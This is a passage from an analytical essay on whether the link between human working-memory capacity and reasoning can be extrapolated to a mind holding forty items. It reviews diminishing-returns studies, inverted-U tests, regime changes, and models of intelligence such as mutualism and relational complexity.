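The anchor cuts the disagreement between the four curves from about 40 SD to about 7 SD without using any student's score. But it constrains only the predicted score on that test. To constrain predictions of how well the mind could reason about harder problems, we would need to know how memory contributes to reasoning when a mind has far more of it than any person.

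## Diminishing returns and optimal values within the human range

Nobody has tested a mind with k = 10, let alone 40, so the nearest evidence comes from people at the top of the human range. If the benefits of ability already shrink among them, the straight line is a poor guide to anything above them. Even if the benefits don't shrink there, they might still shrink at higher levels of ability. Most of the large studies measured general ability instead of k, so they are only indirect evidence about the students' line.

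### Do mental tests correlate less among able people?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists call the positive manifold. They use the letter g for a general ability that would explain it. In 1927 Charles Spearman proposed that the correlations between tests are weaker among abler people, and this became known as his law of diminishing returns. If this holds for memory and reasoning, extra memory may help reasoning less in people who already have plenty.

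*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) describes a typical study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. The researchers divided the children by their scores on a verbal reasoning test and analyzed their scores on seven other tests. A single common component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in the low-scoring group and 36.2% in the high-scoring group. If every pair of tests correlated equally, those figures would mean correlations of about .34 and .26.

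The largest review, *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017), combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that the average correlation falls as ability rises. But only a little more than half of those studies directly supported Spearman, according to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021). For example, *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The difference was in the predicted direction at every age, but after age 7 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

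The tests themselves could produce this pattern. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, objected that the studies supporting it tended to use tests that separate able people poorly. Such tests would weaken the correlations among able people, just as very easy puzzles do. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, found that even modestly lopsided scores were enough to produce the pattern. In their simulations, the traditional method gave weaker correlations among able people when scores had a longer tail above the average than below it, and stronger ones when the longer tail was below.

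Illness and low motivation can have a similar effect. A pupil with a fever does badly on every test, so a low-scoring group will include people whose scores are all low for the same reason. Sorjonen and Melin simulated 10,000 people whose true abilities did not follow Spearman's law, then lowered each person's scores by a different amount to represent illness or low motivation. Test scores then correlated more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers.

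Newer statistical methods have not settled the matter. Korneev and colleagues tried one on the scores of 11,335 military school recruits and on three artificial data sets, only one of which contained a real effect. They could not clearly tell which artificial set contained it. They concluded that when an effect is this subtle, small changes in the scale can hide it or create it.

Even a real fall in the correlation would not show that the line bends. Suppose able students scatter twice as widely around the students' line as other people do. With the same spread of k, their correlation between k and reasoning would be about .12 instead of .24, but each extra item would still go with a reasoning score 0.32 SD higher.

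Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, looked for a bend directly. They used data on 17,979 American children, whom researchers had tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. Leaving aside more specialised abilities, they modelled each test score as

score = a × g + b × g²

with g in SDs. A negative b means that the curve gets flatter as ability rises. Of 34 estimates of b, 26 were significantly negative, two were significantly positive and six were indistinguishable from zero. The slope at any level of ability is a + 2bg, so we can work out from the fifth-grade estimates how steep each curve is among very able children, and where it would peak:

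| Test | a | b | Slope 2 SD above average | Peak of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | .83 | −.001 | .82 | None in practice |
| Mathematics | .84 | −.120 | .36 | 3.5 SD |
| Science | .78 | −.094 | .41 | 4.2 SD |
| Repeating numbers backwards | .60 | −.076 | .30 | 4.0 SD |
| Sorting cards by changing rules | .47 | −.143 | −.11 | 1.6 SD |

In the last row, the curve for card sorting turns down among the ablest 5% of children. This is more likely because the test has a maximum score of 10, which the ablest children approach, than because they get worse at sorting cards as their general ability rises. Reading shows no bend in the same children, so the bends probably depend at least partly on the test. The number task measures working memory, and its curve is only half as steep among very able children as at the average. But that curve predicts memory from general ability, and the prediction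 for k = 40 needs a curve that predicts general ability from memory.

### Does more ability keep paying off?

Outcomes such as university grades, earnings and patents are less affected by test ceilings, or at least by the same ones. Many people think ability helps only up to a threshold. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (2023) mentions researchers who put the threshold at an IQ of about 120.

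In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) tested this "good-enough" view against the view that more is better. NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011) describes their four data sets, which covered 170,286 people. In one, they compared American soldiers' test scores with ratings of their job performance, and in the other three, they compared students' test scores with their later university grades. After checking that scores did not bunch up at the top, they fitted separate slopes for people more than one SD below average, up to one SD below, up to one SD above, and more than one SD above. Performance kept rising with ability in every data set, and the relation was often stronger at the top than at the bottom.

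*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* covers a wider range of outcomes, using data on 48,558 people from four long-term studies in the United States and Britain. Higher cognitive ability in youth went with better results for most educational, occupational, health and social outcomes. It explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variance (correlations of about .04 to .51). Nearly all the departures from a straight-line relationship were too small to matter in practice.

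The data on people far above average come mainly from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American study which found that, among the top 1%, the top quarter earned more doctorates than the bottom quarter. Its researchers avoided a ceiling on scores by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test for university applicants. If ability follows a normal curve, the two quarters average about 3.1 and 2.4 SD above the population mean. So even within the top 1%, a difference of about 0.7 SD went with a clear difference in outcomes. Ability may not have caused the whole difference, since the top quarter may also have been more interested in research.

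*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to contradict all this. It compares the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test taken at about 18. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they levelled off at one SD above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

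But this is a plateau in the average ability of people at each level of earnings. To learn whether ability keeps paying off, we need the average earnings of people at each level of ability. The two can have different shapes. Imagine 100 able workers and 900 average ones:

| | High earners | Extreme earners |
|---|---|---|
| Able workers (100) | 30 | 3 |
| Average workers (900) | 90 | 9 |
| Share of earners who are able | 25% | 25% |

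An able worker is three times as likely as an average one to become an extreme earner, even though ability appears to plateau among top earners, with extreme earners no more able than high earners. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Denrell and Liu in which luck can make the most successful people less able on average than the moderately successful. This happens because moderately able people are so much more numerous that the lucky ones among them outnumber the exceptionally able.

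The military test could also have failed to distinguish among the highest scorers. Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog that reproduces some of the study's details, reports that men received a score from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5.45 and an SD of 1.98. The highest possible score was therefore only 1.8 SD above average.

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because Finland's army uses a similar nine-point score and the Finnish data show no plateau. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found that average ability rises increasingly fast among the best-paid Finnish men. Earnings also rise with ability throughout the range, slightly more steeply near the top. A later study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found the same pattern in Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men from each country.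 Terviö calls the difference between the Finnish and Swedish results a mystery. One suggestion is that the two countries' records separate earnings from investment income differently, which would matter most for rich people.

Terviö also cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of men with the highest score on the army's matrix puzzles had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median. This is some evidence that reasoning scores continue to matter at the top of the range.

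Overall, the evidence is against a general plateau up to about 3 SD above average, but it is much weaker evidence for a straight line. Ability in these studies is a norm-referenced score, so stretching the top of the scale could turn a steepening curve into a straight or flattening one without changing anyone's rank. A count of items such as k does not have that problem, but nobody has followed hundreds of thousands of people whose k was known.

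### Inverted-U curves

Some abilities may help up to a point and then do harm. Psychologists who hold this view give the example of persistence. Someone who gives up too soon abandons good ideas, and someone who never gives up wastes time on bad ones. A simple formula for this is

performance = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) ÷ (t + 5)

where t is the number of seconds spent on one goal before switching to another. The top of the fraction is the payoff from the goal, which rises quickly at first and then levels off at 1. The bottom is the total time spent, including five seconds to switch. Performance is therefore payoff per second:

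| Seconds on one goal | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.040 |

Performance peaks where the slope is zero, which happens when e^(0.6t) = 4 + 0.6t, or t ≈ 2.9 seconds. At 20 seconds, performance is 62% below the peak. A drug that made everyone persist two seconds longer would help a person who usually gives up after one second and slightly harm a person who usually stops after three.

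In the same formula, 0.6 is the rate at which the payoff arrives. For a mind that worked ten times faster, the rate would be 6, the best time to switch would be about 0.6 seconds, and performance at that point would rise to 0.174. Even an infinitely fast mind could not exceed 0.2, because switching would still take five seconds. So persistence has an optimum, whereas more speed brings diminishing returns but never lowers performance, as long as the mind adjusts its persistence to suit.

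Whether k is more like persistence or more like speed may depend on whether a mind can leave some of its places empty. If a mind with forty places can leave most of them empty when four are enough, the extra capacity should not hurt, but if it can't help filling them, it may be slower to find what matters. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no distinct limits. He had trouble recognising faces because he remembered every changing expression instead of the few features that stay the same. His case illustrates how a mind could store more than it can usefully sort, though he is only one man, and an unusual long-term memory is not the same as a large k.

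### Drugs that help weaker performers

Some drug studies fit an inverted U. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. In 2009 Martha Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine before a test of finding a word that links three others. Weak performers did better on the drug and strong performers did worse.

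These results have held up only in part. Farah's experiment had 16 participants. In 2013 she and two colleagues tried amphetamine on 46 healthy young adults and found no general improvement. Weaker performers gained on a minority of the tasks, including matrix puzzles. The volunteers believed the drug had helped them more than it had. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people three stimulants on different days and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag of limited size. People worked longer on the drugs but made worse choices. Those who were above average on a placebo tended to fall below average after taking a stimulant.

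Chance can create part of such a pattern. If scores on two days correlate at .7, people who scored one SD below average on the placebo day will average only 0.7 SD below on another day, even if the pill is inert, because some of them had a bad day. People who scored one SD above average will drop by an average of 0.3 SD. This regression to the mean looks like the effect of a drug that helps low scorers and harms high scorers. It pulls people towards the average but not past it, so it can't fully explain the reversal that Bowman and colleagues reported. Randall and colleagues' result is also less vulnerable to it because they grouped people by IQ.

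The studies give some support to the idea that attention has an optimal level, which able people may already be near. They provide little evidence about capacity, since no one has shown that these drugs raise k by a whole item or more. When a stimulant makes a volunteer too focused, the volunteer's capacity stays the same.

### Why evolution did not make us smarter

Another argument against "more is better" is based on natural selection. In 1999 Tang and colleagues improved the memory of mice by making their brains produce more of a receptor involved in learning. The usual explanation for why wild animals don't already have such a small change is that better memory also has drawbacks, and that evolution stopped where the drawbacks of the next improvement would have outweighed its benefits.

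A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a mind divides a fixed supply of attention between a task and its surroundings, and that the benefit of each is the square root of the attention it gets:

| Attention to the task | Attention to surroundings | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.41 (slightly lower) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

In the first three rows the supply is 1, and moving away from an even split loses more on one side than it gains on the other. In the last row the supply is 2, and the mind does better at both. There is some evidence that people face a trade-off like the one in the first three rows, since people with large working memories are less likely to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore.

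The argument gives us reason to expect that higher capacity has a drawback, but the drawback need not be worse reasoning. If evolution had set k at the best value for reasoning, the curve would be flat at its peak there, and students slightly above and below average would reason about equally well. Instead, reasoning rises by 0.32 SD per item. If even part of that slope is causal, the average person has less capacity than would be best for solving puzzles, and something other than worse reasoning must have limited capacity.

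In their 2009 essay *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg discuss where the optimal value of a trait might lie. They recommend asking why a proposed enhancement has not already evolved, and they accept several kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed. A brain that burned more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but people with plenty to eat can sustain one. The enhancement may also be something we value that evolution does not favour, such as solving more puzzles without leaving more descendants. Or evolution may have been unable to reach a better design because every small step towards it made things worse.

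The first kind of answer is especially strong for a mind without a human body. A machine doesn't share the limits that Sotala mentioned, the birth canal and the brain's energy supply, so an optimum that evolution reached under those limits may not apply to it. But other drawbacks would remain. Any mind that divides limited attention between a task and its surroundings faces the trade-off in the table, and any mind that takes time to switch goals can persist with one for too long. Applying Bostrom and Sandberg's reply to k = 40 would require showing that the limit on human capacity comes from the body and not from the difficulty of managing many items at once. Psychologists disagree about which it is.

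### Testing for an inverted U

Researchers usually look for an inverted U by fitting a parabola, y = ax + bx², and checking whether b is significantly negative. Simonsohn (2017) explains in *Two-lines* why this doesn't work. A parabola can't level off or keep rising ever more slowly, so one that flattens must eventually turn down. In some realistic conditions, the test will always report an inverted U when the true curve is a logarithm, which never turns down.

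In the students' example, suppose the true relation is the logarithm from the earlier comparison of curves, and we fit a parabola to a very large sample of students. The best-fitting parabola peaks at about six items, just beyond the highest possible student average. At k = 40, it predicts a score roughly 70 SD below average, while the true score is 2.6 SD above average.

Simonsohn instead fits two straight lines, one to the low values of x and one to the high values. If the first line rises and the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant, there is an inverted U. The main difficulty is choosing where to divide the data. His "Robin Hood" procedure moves the dividing point to give more data to the line with weaker evidence, which makes a real reversal easier to detect.

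A commenter on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2014) objected to an early version of the method because the two lines don't meet, and preferred one line with a bend in it. Simonsohn replies that each line only has to give the average slope on its own side, not draw the true curve, and that forcing the lines to meet would mix the two sides and produce false reversals. Another critic, Yair Heller, found a real fault. The test gave a false reversal about 20% of the time when scores scattered more widely on one side than the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for uneven scatter.

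*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) applies the test to a study of 188 workers, which had concluded that people are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. The fitted parabola peaked at 4.5 on a seven-point scale of AI use, but the two-line test found no significant reversal (p = .81). About 38% of the workers had scores between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% had scores between 6 and 7. Fitting the steep rise at low scores forced the parabola to decline at high scores, where there were too few workers to prevent it. When Simonsohn removed the workers with the lowest scores, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

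The fifth-graders' card-sorting curve is a good candidate for the same two-lines test, because it was fitted with a squared term and its peak lies inside the range. The other curves in that table peak at 3.5 SD or higher, where a sample of 18,000 would contain only a handful of children, so the test could not confirm them.

### Projecting the shape upward

A researcher who found no inverted U among people could say that more capacity had not yet begun to do harm, which supports a short projection. A mind with k = 6 would be one item above the highest possible student average, and the four curves from the earlier comparison put it between 0.6 and 0.9 SD above the average student. If capacity causes the correlation and the mind otherwise works like ours, we can reasonably expect it to reason somewhat better than most people.

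We can infer much less from the same result about a mind with forty items. If the parabola from that comparison were the true curve, a two-lines test on a million students would correctly show no reversal, because the peak lies beyond any score they could get. On that curve, a mind with forty items would reason far worse than the average student.

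## Changes in how the system works at large values

The line, the logarithm, the saturating curve and the parabola give different predictions for a mind with forty items, but using any of them assumes that one formula holds from one item to forty. A *regime change* is a point beyond which a different mechanism determines the outcome, so the old relation no longer holds.

A litre of water warms by one degree for every 4.2 kilojoules of heat. Measurements between 20 °C and 60 °C would fall on an almost perfectly straight line, and extending that line would predict that 546 kilojoules heats the water from 20 °C to 150 °C. In an open pan, however, the water stops warming at about 100 °C, because the heat then turns it into steam. The graph of a cup of coffee cooling on a table also bends, as the temperature falls more and more slowly, but the coffee loses heat to the room in the same way throughout.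 Careful measurements of the coffee's first few minutes would show this bend, whereas the measurements of the water show no sign that it will boil.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe both kinds of failure. Goodhart's law is the observation that statistical relationships tend to break down once people use them to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant call the breakdown "extremal" when someone pushes a measure to values far from those where the relationship was observed. A builder who raises k to forty to get better reasoning is doing this.

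Sometimes the true relationship stays the same, but the model is too simple for the new range because it omits terms that were too small to notice in the old data. If the parabola were the true curve, its squared term would lower the score of a student with k = 4.78 by only 0.07 SD, but that of a mind with k = 40 by 40 SD. More data from the old range can help here, because the term affects the students too.

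In other cases the mechanism really changes. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest formula for this is

goal = measure + x, if the measure is at most *a*

goal = measure + y, if the measure is above *a*

If *a* is ten items, no student's score depends on y, so we would learn nothing about y by testing more students. Some physical systems also work differently at large values. Wind speed, for example, depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. In the formula only the level shifts, but the slope can change too, as it does when heated water reaches its boiling point and its temperature stops rising.

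Manheim and Garrabrant also include faulty measurement. If a wind gauge reads too low in a storm, the relation between measured wind and damage changes even though the relation between actual wind and damage doesn't. The 36-puzzle test has a similar fault, since it gives the same score to any two minds that solve every puzzle.

### The range over which a cause works

A causal relationship can break down at large values. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it (Hooke's law), but a heavy enough weight deforms the spring, and the law no longer holds. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) uses springs to explain that if X causes Y, the relation between them must hold under some interventions on X, but need not hold under all of them. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X.

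*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) uses the term "domain of invariance" for the set of changes under which a relation still holds. In an example Woodward takes from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, a driver on a flat, dry road could measure very accurately how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The pedal does control the speed, but a hill, a headwind or a change to the engine would alter the relation, and pressing hard enough would break the pedal. The laws of thermodynamics, which also govern the engine, would hold through all these changes.

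The students' slope of 0.32 SD per item is probably more like the pedal than thermodynamics. The slope depends on how attention, speed and knowledge work in people, and nobody knows how many of these three a builder would have to change to make a mind that can hold forty items.

### Three theories that explain the same correlations

Psychologists disagree about what produces the positive manifold. Three theories explain it reasonably well, but they predict different results when someone raises one capacity and leaves the others alone.

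The oldest theory is that g affects every score. Like concentration in the earlier example, g could account for the whole correlation of .24 even if memory had no effect on reasoning. Adding places to memory would then raise the memory score and leave reasoning unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of changing a pupil's grade without teaching the pupil anything.

But this conclusion depends on what g is. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list processing speed, brain size and working memory itself among the candidates for g. If working memory capacity were the common cause, raising it would raise all the other scores.

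Van der Maas and colleagues propose a second theory, mutualism, which needs no common cause. Mental processes help each other develop. For instance, children with better short-term memory can learn better strategies, and better strategies let them use their short-term memory more efficiently. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

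Here x_i is the level of process i and a_i is how fast it grows. K_i is the level it would reach alone, given limits such as the size of the brain system involved, and M_ij is how much process j helps it. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by a_i x_i and multiplying by K_i then gives

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

so each process ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

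Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each and drew every K independently. The processes didn't correlate when every M was zero, but they correlated at about .5 when every M was .05, and a single factor then fitted the scores well. A simulated common cause produced nearly the same correlations. Some versions of the two theories are mathematically equivalent in this respect, so ordinary test scores can't show which of them is right.

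Now take just two processes, memory and reasoning, each with K = 1 and M = 0.2. Both settle at 1.25, because 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.25. If a builder raises memory's K to 12, which is close to the ratio between forty items and the students' average, the two equations give a reasoning level of about 3.5:

| Memory's own limit (K) | Final level of memory | Final level of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
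| 2 | 2.29 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 104 | 21.9 |

Of the three theories, this one is the most favourable to the students' line, because reasoning keeps rising in a straight line. But the students' line would still be too steep. Its slope reflects help in both directions between memory and reasoning, whereas enlarging memory raises reasoning mainly through the help that memory gives. If K varies equally for both processes, a correlation of .24 requires an M of only about 0.12. A memory 49 SD above average would then raise reasoning by 6 SD instead of 11.8. The discrepancy grows with the number of processes. In the simulation with 16, where the correlation was about .5, raising one process by an SD would eventually raise each of the others by only a sixth of an SD.

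The model's behavior also changes once M passes a threshold. With 16 identical processes and K = 3, each process settles at 3 ÷ (1 − 15M), which is 12 when M is .05, 30 when M is .06 and 300 when M is .066. When M is .07, every process grows forever. Van der Maas and colleagues consider unlimited growth unrealistic and avoid values of M that produce it. But if a larger memory also became more useful to the other processes, a small rise in M could matter far more than the rise in K. We couldn't learn this from people, because in the model they all have about the same M.

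Because the help in this model happens during development, its benefits may also take years to appear. This fits the first-graders in Mainz, whose memory improved at once but whose puzzle scores improved only after six months. Adding places to a fully developed mind might do less than the equation implies.

The third theory is process overlap, which holds that tests correlate because they use some of the same processes. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, present it as a formula for the chance of solving a test question:

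P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Each p is the chance of getting through the part of the question that belongs to one domain, such as spatial processing or control of attention. Within a domain, the formula adds abilities together:

p = e^S ÷ (1 + e^S), where S = Σ a(θ − b)

Here θ is a person's ability on one process, b is the difficulty, a is the slope, and the sum is over the processes in that domain. One strong spatial process can therefore make up for a weak one, but strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another, because failing any part means failing the question.

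If the success rates in three domains are .8, .8 and .7, a person solves .8 × .8 × .7, or about 45% of such questions. Here is what happens when the first domain depends on one ability, with a slope of 1, and only that ability improves:

| Improvement in the ability | Success in its domain | Success on the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% |
| 1 SD | 92% | 51% |
| 2 SD | 97% | 54% |
| 5 SD | 99.8% | 56% |
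| 49 SD | 100% | 56% |

The first two SDs bring most of the benefit. After that, nearly all the failures come from the other two domains. According to Conway and colleagues, the main bottleneck in people is a set of attention processes that many different tests require, whereas holding information is more specific to a domain. If they are right, forty places would prevent storage failures but not attention failures. They admit that the theory doesn't yet specify what these attention processes are.

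Under the same formula, the gain is much larger when memory is the main obstacle. If the success rate is .01 for memory and .8 and .7 for the other two factors, perfecting memory raises overall success from about half a percent to 56%.

Training experiments could in principle separate these theories, but the memory gains so far are too small. Training typically raises memory by 0.3 SD, which should raise reasoning by about 0.04 SD in the two-process mutualism model. If a common cause is responsible instead, reasoning should not change, and even the 87 studies together could hardly detect so small a difference.

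### When the whole problem fits

Whichever theory is right, extra memory capacity can stop helping once a whole problem fits in memory. If a test had equal numbers of puzzles that required holding two, three, four, five and six items at once, and people solved every puzzle that fit in their memory, those with capacities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of it. Their scores would rise in a straight line with capacity. A mind with a capacity of 6 would solve everything, and one with a capacity of 40 would do no better. Adding more puzzles of the same kinds wouldn't separate them, because none would require holding a seventh item.

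Longer problems don't necessarily need more places. Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* that the load depends on the most demanding step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one requires keeping track of little more than the running total.

People also rearrange problems to fit what they can process at once. One method, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation, is to split a problem into steps and do them one after another. Another is chunking, which combines several quantities into one. A driver, for example, can treat speed as a single quantity instead of thinking about distance and time. But chunking hides the relations inside the chunk. To work out what happens to speed when the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to think about distance and time separately again.

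People write reasoning tests for other people, so nearly all the puzzles can be solved with a human memory. On these tests, extra memory capacity may well stop helping not far above the human range. That would be a change in how the system works even if each extra item students could hold in memory helped them equally.

### Problems that no person can hold in mind

Other problems may have the opposite pattern, where extra capacity doesn't help until there is enough of it. Halford and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its *relational complexity*, the number of variables a person must consider together. If our choice of restaurant depends only on how much money we have, there are two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, there are three. If hunger also changes the effect of both, there are four.

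Relating statements to each other seems to take effort beyond that of remembering them. In a 1986 experiment, adults read that Tom was smarter than John and then that John was smarter than Stan, while saying "beep" whenever they heard a tone. They responded to the tone more slowly when combining the two statements into one order than when doing a closely matched task that required no combining.

Halford and colleagues concluded from many experiments that adults can relate about four variables at once. They call this a soft limit because performance gets worse gradually. To relate more variables, people have to split or chunk the problem. This is hard with some sentences, such as "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept, but readers struggle to work out any of this before they reach the end.

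Halford later tested the limit directly with statistical interactions. For example, a medicine might outperform a placebo by more in women than in men, and this sex difference might be larger among smokers. This is a three-way interaction, and a reader can't understand it by looking at the medicine, sex and smoking separately. Participants had to complete descriptions of such patterns to match bar graphs. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005) describes the participants as 30 academics and quotes comments on the four-way problems such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

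If every student fails the five-way problems, their scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with k. A researcher might conclude that capacity is irrelevant to these problems, when in fact nobody has enough of it. A mind that could relate six variables might solve most of them. Human data would show no sign of this upward regime change, because the line through the students' scores would be flat at chance level.

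Children's development offers some evidence that such changes happen. Halford and colleagues argue that children can handle more complex relations as they get older, and that relational complexity also separates people from other primates. For example, predicting which way a balance will tip can require relating four variables: the weight and its distance from the centre on each side. A child who can relate only two might compare the weights but would get the answer wrong whenever the distances mattered. Children also gain experience as they get older, so development alone can't prove that capacity is responsible.

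The practical gain may be smaller than the gain on a test. People can find a five-way interaction by writing down the numbers and subtracting them in pairs, or by using a computer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between three pegs, planning the first move involves four variables with two discs, six with three and eight with four. Players stay within their limit by treating several small discs as one block. A mind with a larger relational capacity would have a clear advantage only where no such trick works, or where finding the trick is the hard part. Halford and colleagues suggest that this may be true of creative work, which often involves new relations that nobody yet knows how to split or chunk.

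### The cost of combining forty items

Being able to combine more items is useful only if the mind can find the right combinations. The number of possibilities grows much faster than the number of items:

| Items | Pairs | Groups of one to four | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 385 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 780 | 102,090 | about 10¹² |

If a mind took a millisecond to check a combination, it would need 16 milliseconds to check every subset of a set of four items and about 35 years for a set of forty. Even if it checked only groups of one to four of the forty items, it would need 102 seconds.

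Choosing what to combine could therefore replace storage as the bottleneck. A student with four items in mind can try almost every combination, so a poor method of choosing does little harm. The same method could be useless with forty items, and we could learn little from the students' scores about whether a mind had a better one. A mind could avoid checking every combination by ignoring most of its items, but it might then gain much less than its number of places suggests.

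There may also be a physical cost. In one of the neural network models that Halford and colleagues describe, the network represents each variable as a list of numbers. To store a relation, it needs a grid with one dimension for each variable and another for the name of the relation. If each list contains 16 numbers, the grid needs this many units:

| Variables in the relation | Units needed |
|---|---|
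| 2 | 16³ = 4,096 |
| 4 | 16⁵ = about 1 million |
| 5 | 16⁶ = about 17 million |
| 40 | 16⁴¹ = about 2 × 10⁴⁹ |

The last figure is about a sixth of the number of atoms in the Earth. Storing the forty lists separately would take only 640 units. If brains worked like this, a builder could give a mind enough storage for forty coloured squares without enabling it to relate even ten of them. In that case, k would no longer be a good guide to reasoning.

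It is uncertain whether brains work like this. Halford and colleagues found that a five-dimensional grid could still distinguish stored facts from false ones after they deleted 94% of its units, which left it with as many as an intact four-dimensional grid. Other models represent relations through timing, with each variable firing at its own moment in a repeating cycle. Only about five moments fit into a cycle, which also gives a limit of about four variables plus the name of the relation. A builder could perhaps add variables to such a system by making the timing more precise, and the resources needed might rise much more slowly than with grids. The two models make similar predictions about human performance, but they have very different implications for a mind that handles forty items.

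### Does a small memory help learning?

Some psychologists have argued that a small memory can be an advantage, so enlarging it would do harm. In 2000, Yaakov Kareev argued that a small memory helps people notice correlations. A correlation calculated from a few cases is more often above the true value than below it, so someone who remembers only about seven cases should find real correlations easier to notice.

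The effect exists, but it is small. If the true correlation is .5, seven cases show a correlation above .5 about 54% of the time, and forty cases do so about 52% of the time. In 2005 Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected that Kareev had paid too little attention to false alarms. Small samples also show strong correlations between things that have nothing to do with each other. We can calculate how much this matters for someone who believes in a correlation whenever the remembered cases show one above some threshold:

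| Cases remembered | Threshold | Notices a true correlation of .5 | Sees a correlation when the true value is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | .5 | 54% | 13% |
| 40 | .5 | 52% | 0.05% |
| 40 | .18 | 99% | 13% |

With the same threshold, the smaller memory detects slightly more real correlations but produces about 250 times as many false alarms. If false alarms don't matter much, the larger memory can use a lower threshold and detect nearly every real correlation. So a mind with more places has no disadvantage here as long as it adjusts its threshold.

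Elissa Newport suggested in 1990 that limited memory helps children learn languages. Children may retain only small pieces of what they hear, such as a word ending, and so discover which pieces recur. Adults can remember whole phrases, so they may not notice the parts. Van der Maas and colleagues mention this idea when discussing the possibility that some mental processes hinder each other, which would make some values of M negative.

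Jeffrey Elman's neural network experiments in 1993 seemed to support Newport. His network had to predict the next word in sentences, some of which contained complicated clauses. It failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when he initially erased its memory every three or four words and then gradually lengthened the interval.

But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut got the opposite result in 1999. Their networks learned similar languages well with a full memory and the full range of sentences. Starting small gave no advantage and sometimes made the results worse. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed partly because its initial connections were too weak. Their result undermines Elman's simulation, but it doesn't rule out Newport's explanation of how children learn.

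Even if Newport is right, a small memory helps only in the early stages of learning, and Elman's successful network had its full memory by the end. A builder could start a mind with four places in memory and add the rest later. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that a mind that already knows a language would reason worse with forty.

### Signs of a coming regime change

A regime change is easier to foresee when we know the mechanism. The ideal gas law, PV = RT for one mole of gas, is a simple relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Woodward compares it with the van der Waals law,

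(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where b depends on the size of the molecules and a on the attraction between them. For carbon dioxide at 77 °C, the two laws agree to within 0.4% when a mole fills 25 litres. In a tenth of a litre, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 291 bar and the van der Waals law 144. Since b is about 0.04 litres for carbon dioxide, someone who knew the molecules' size could tell in advance that the simple law would fail at such a small volume, even if all their measurements came from large ones.

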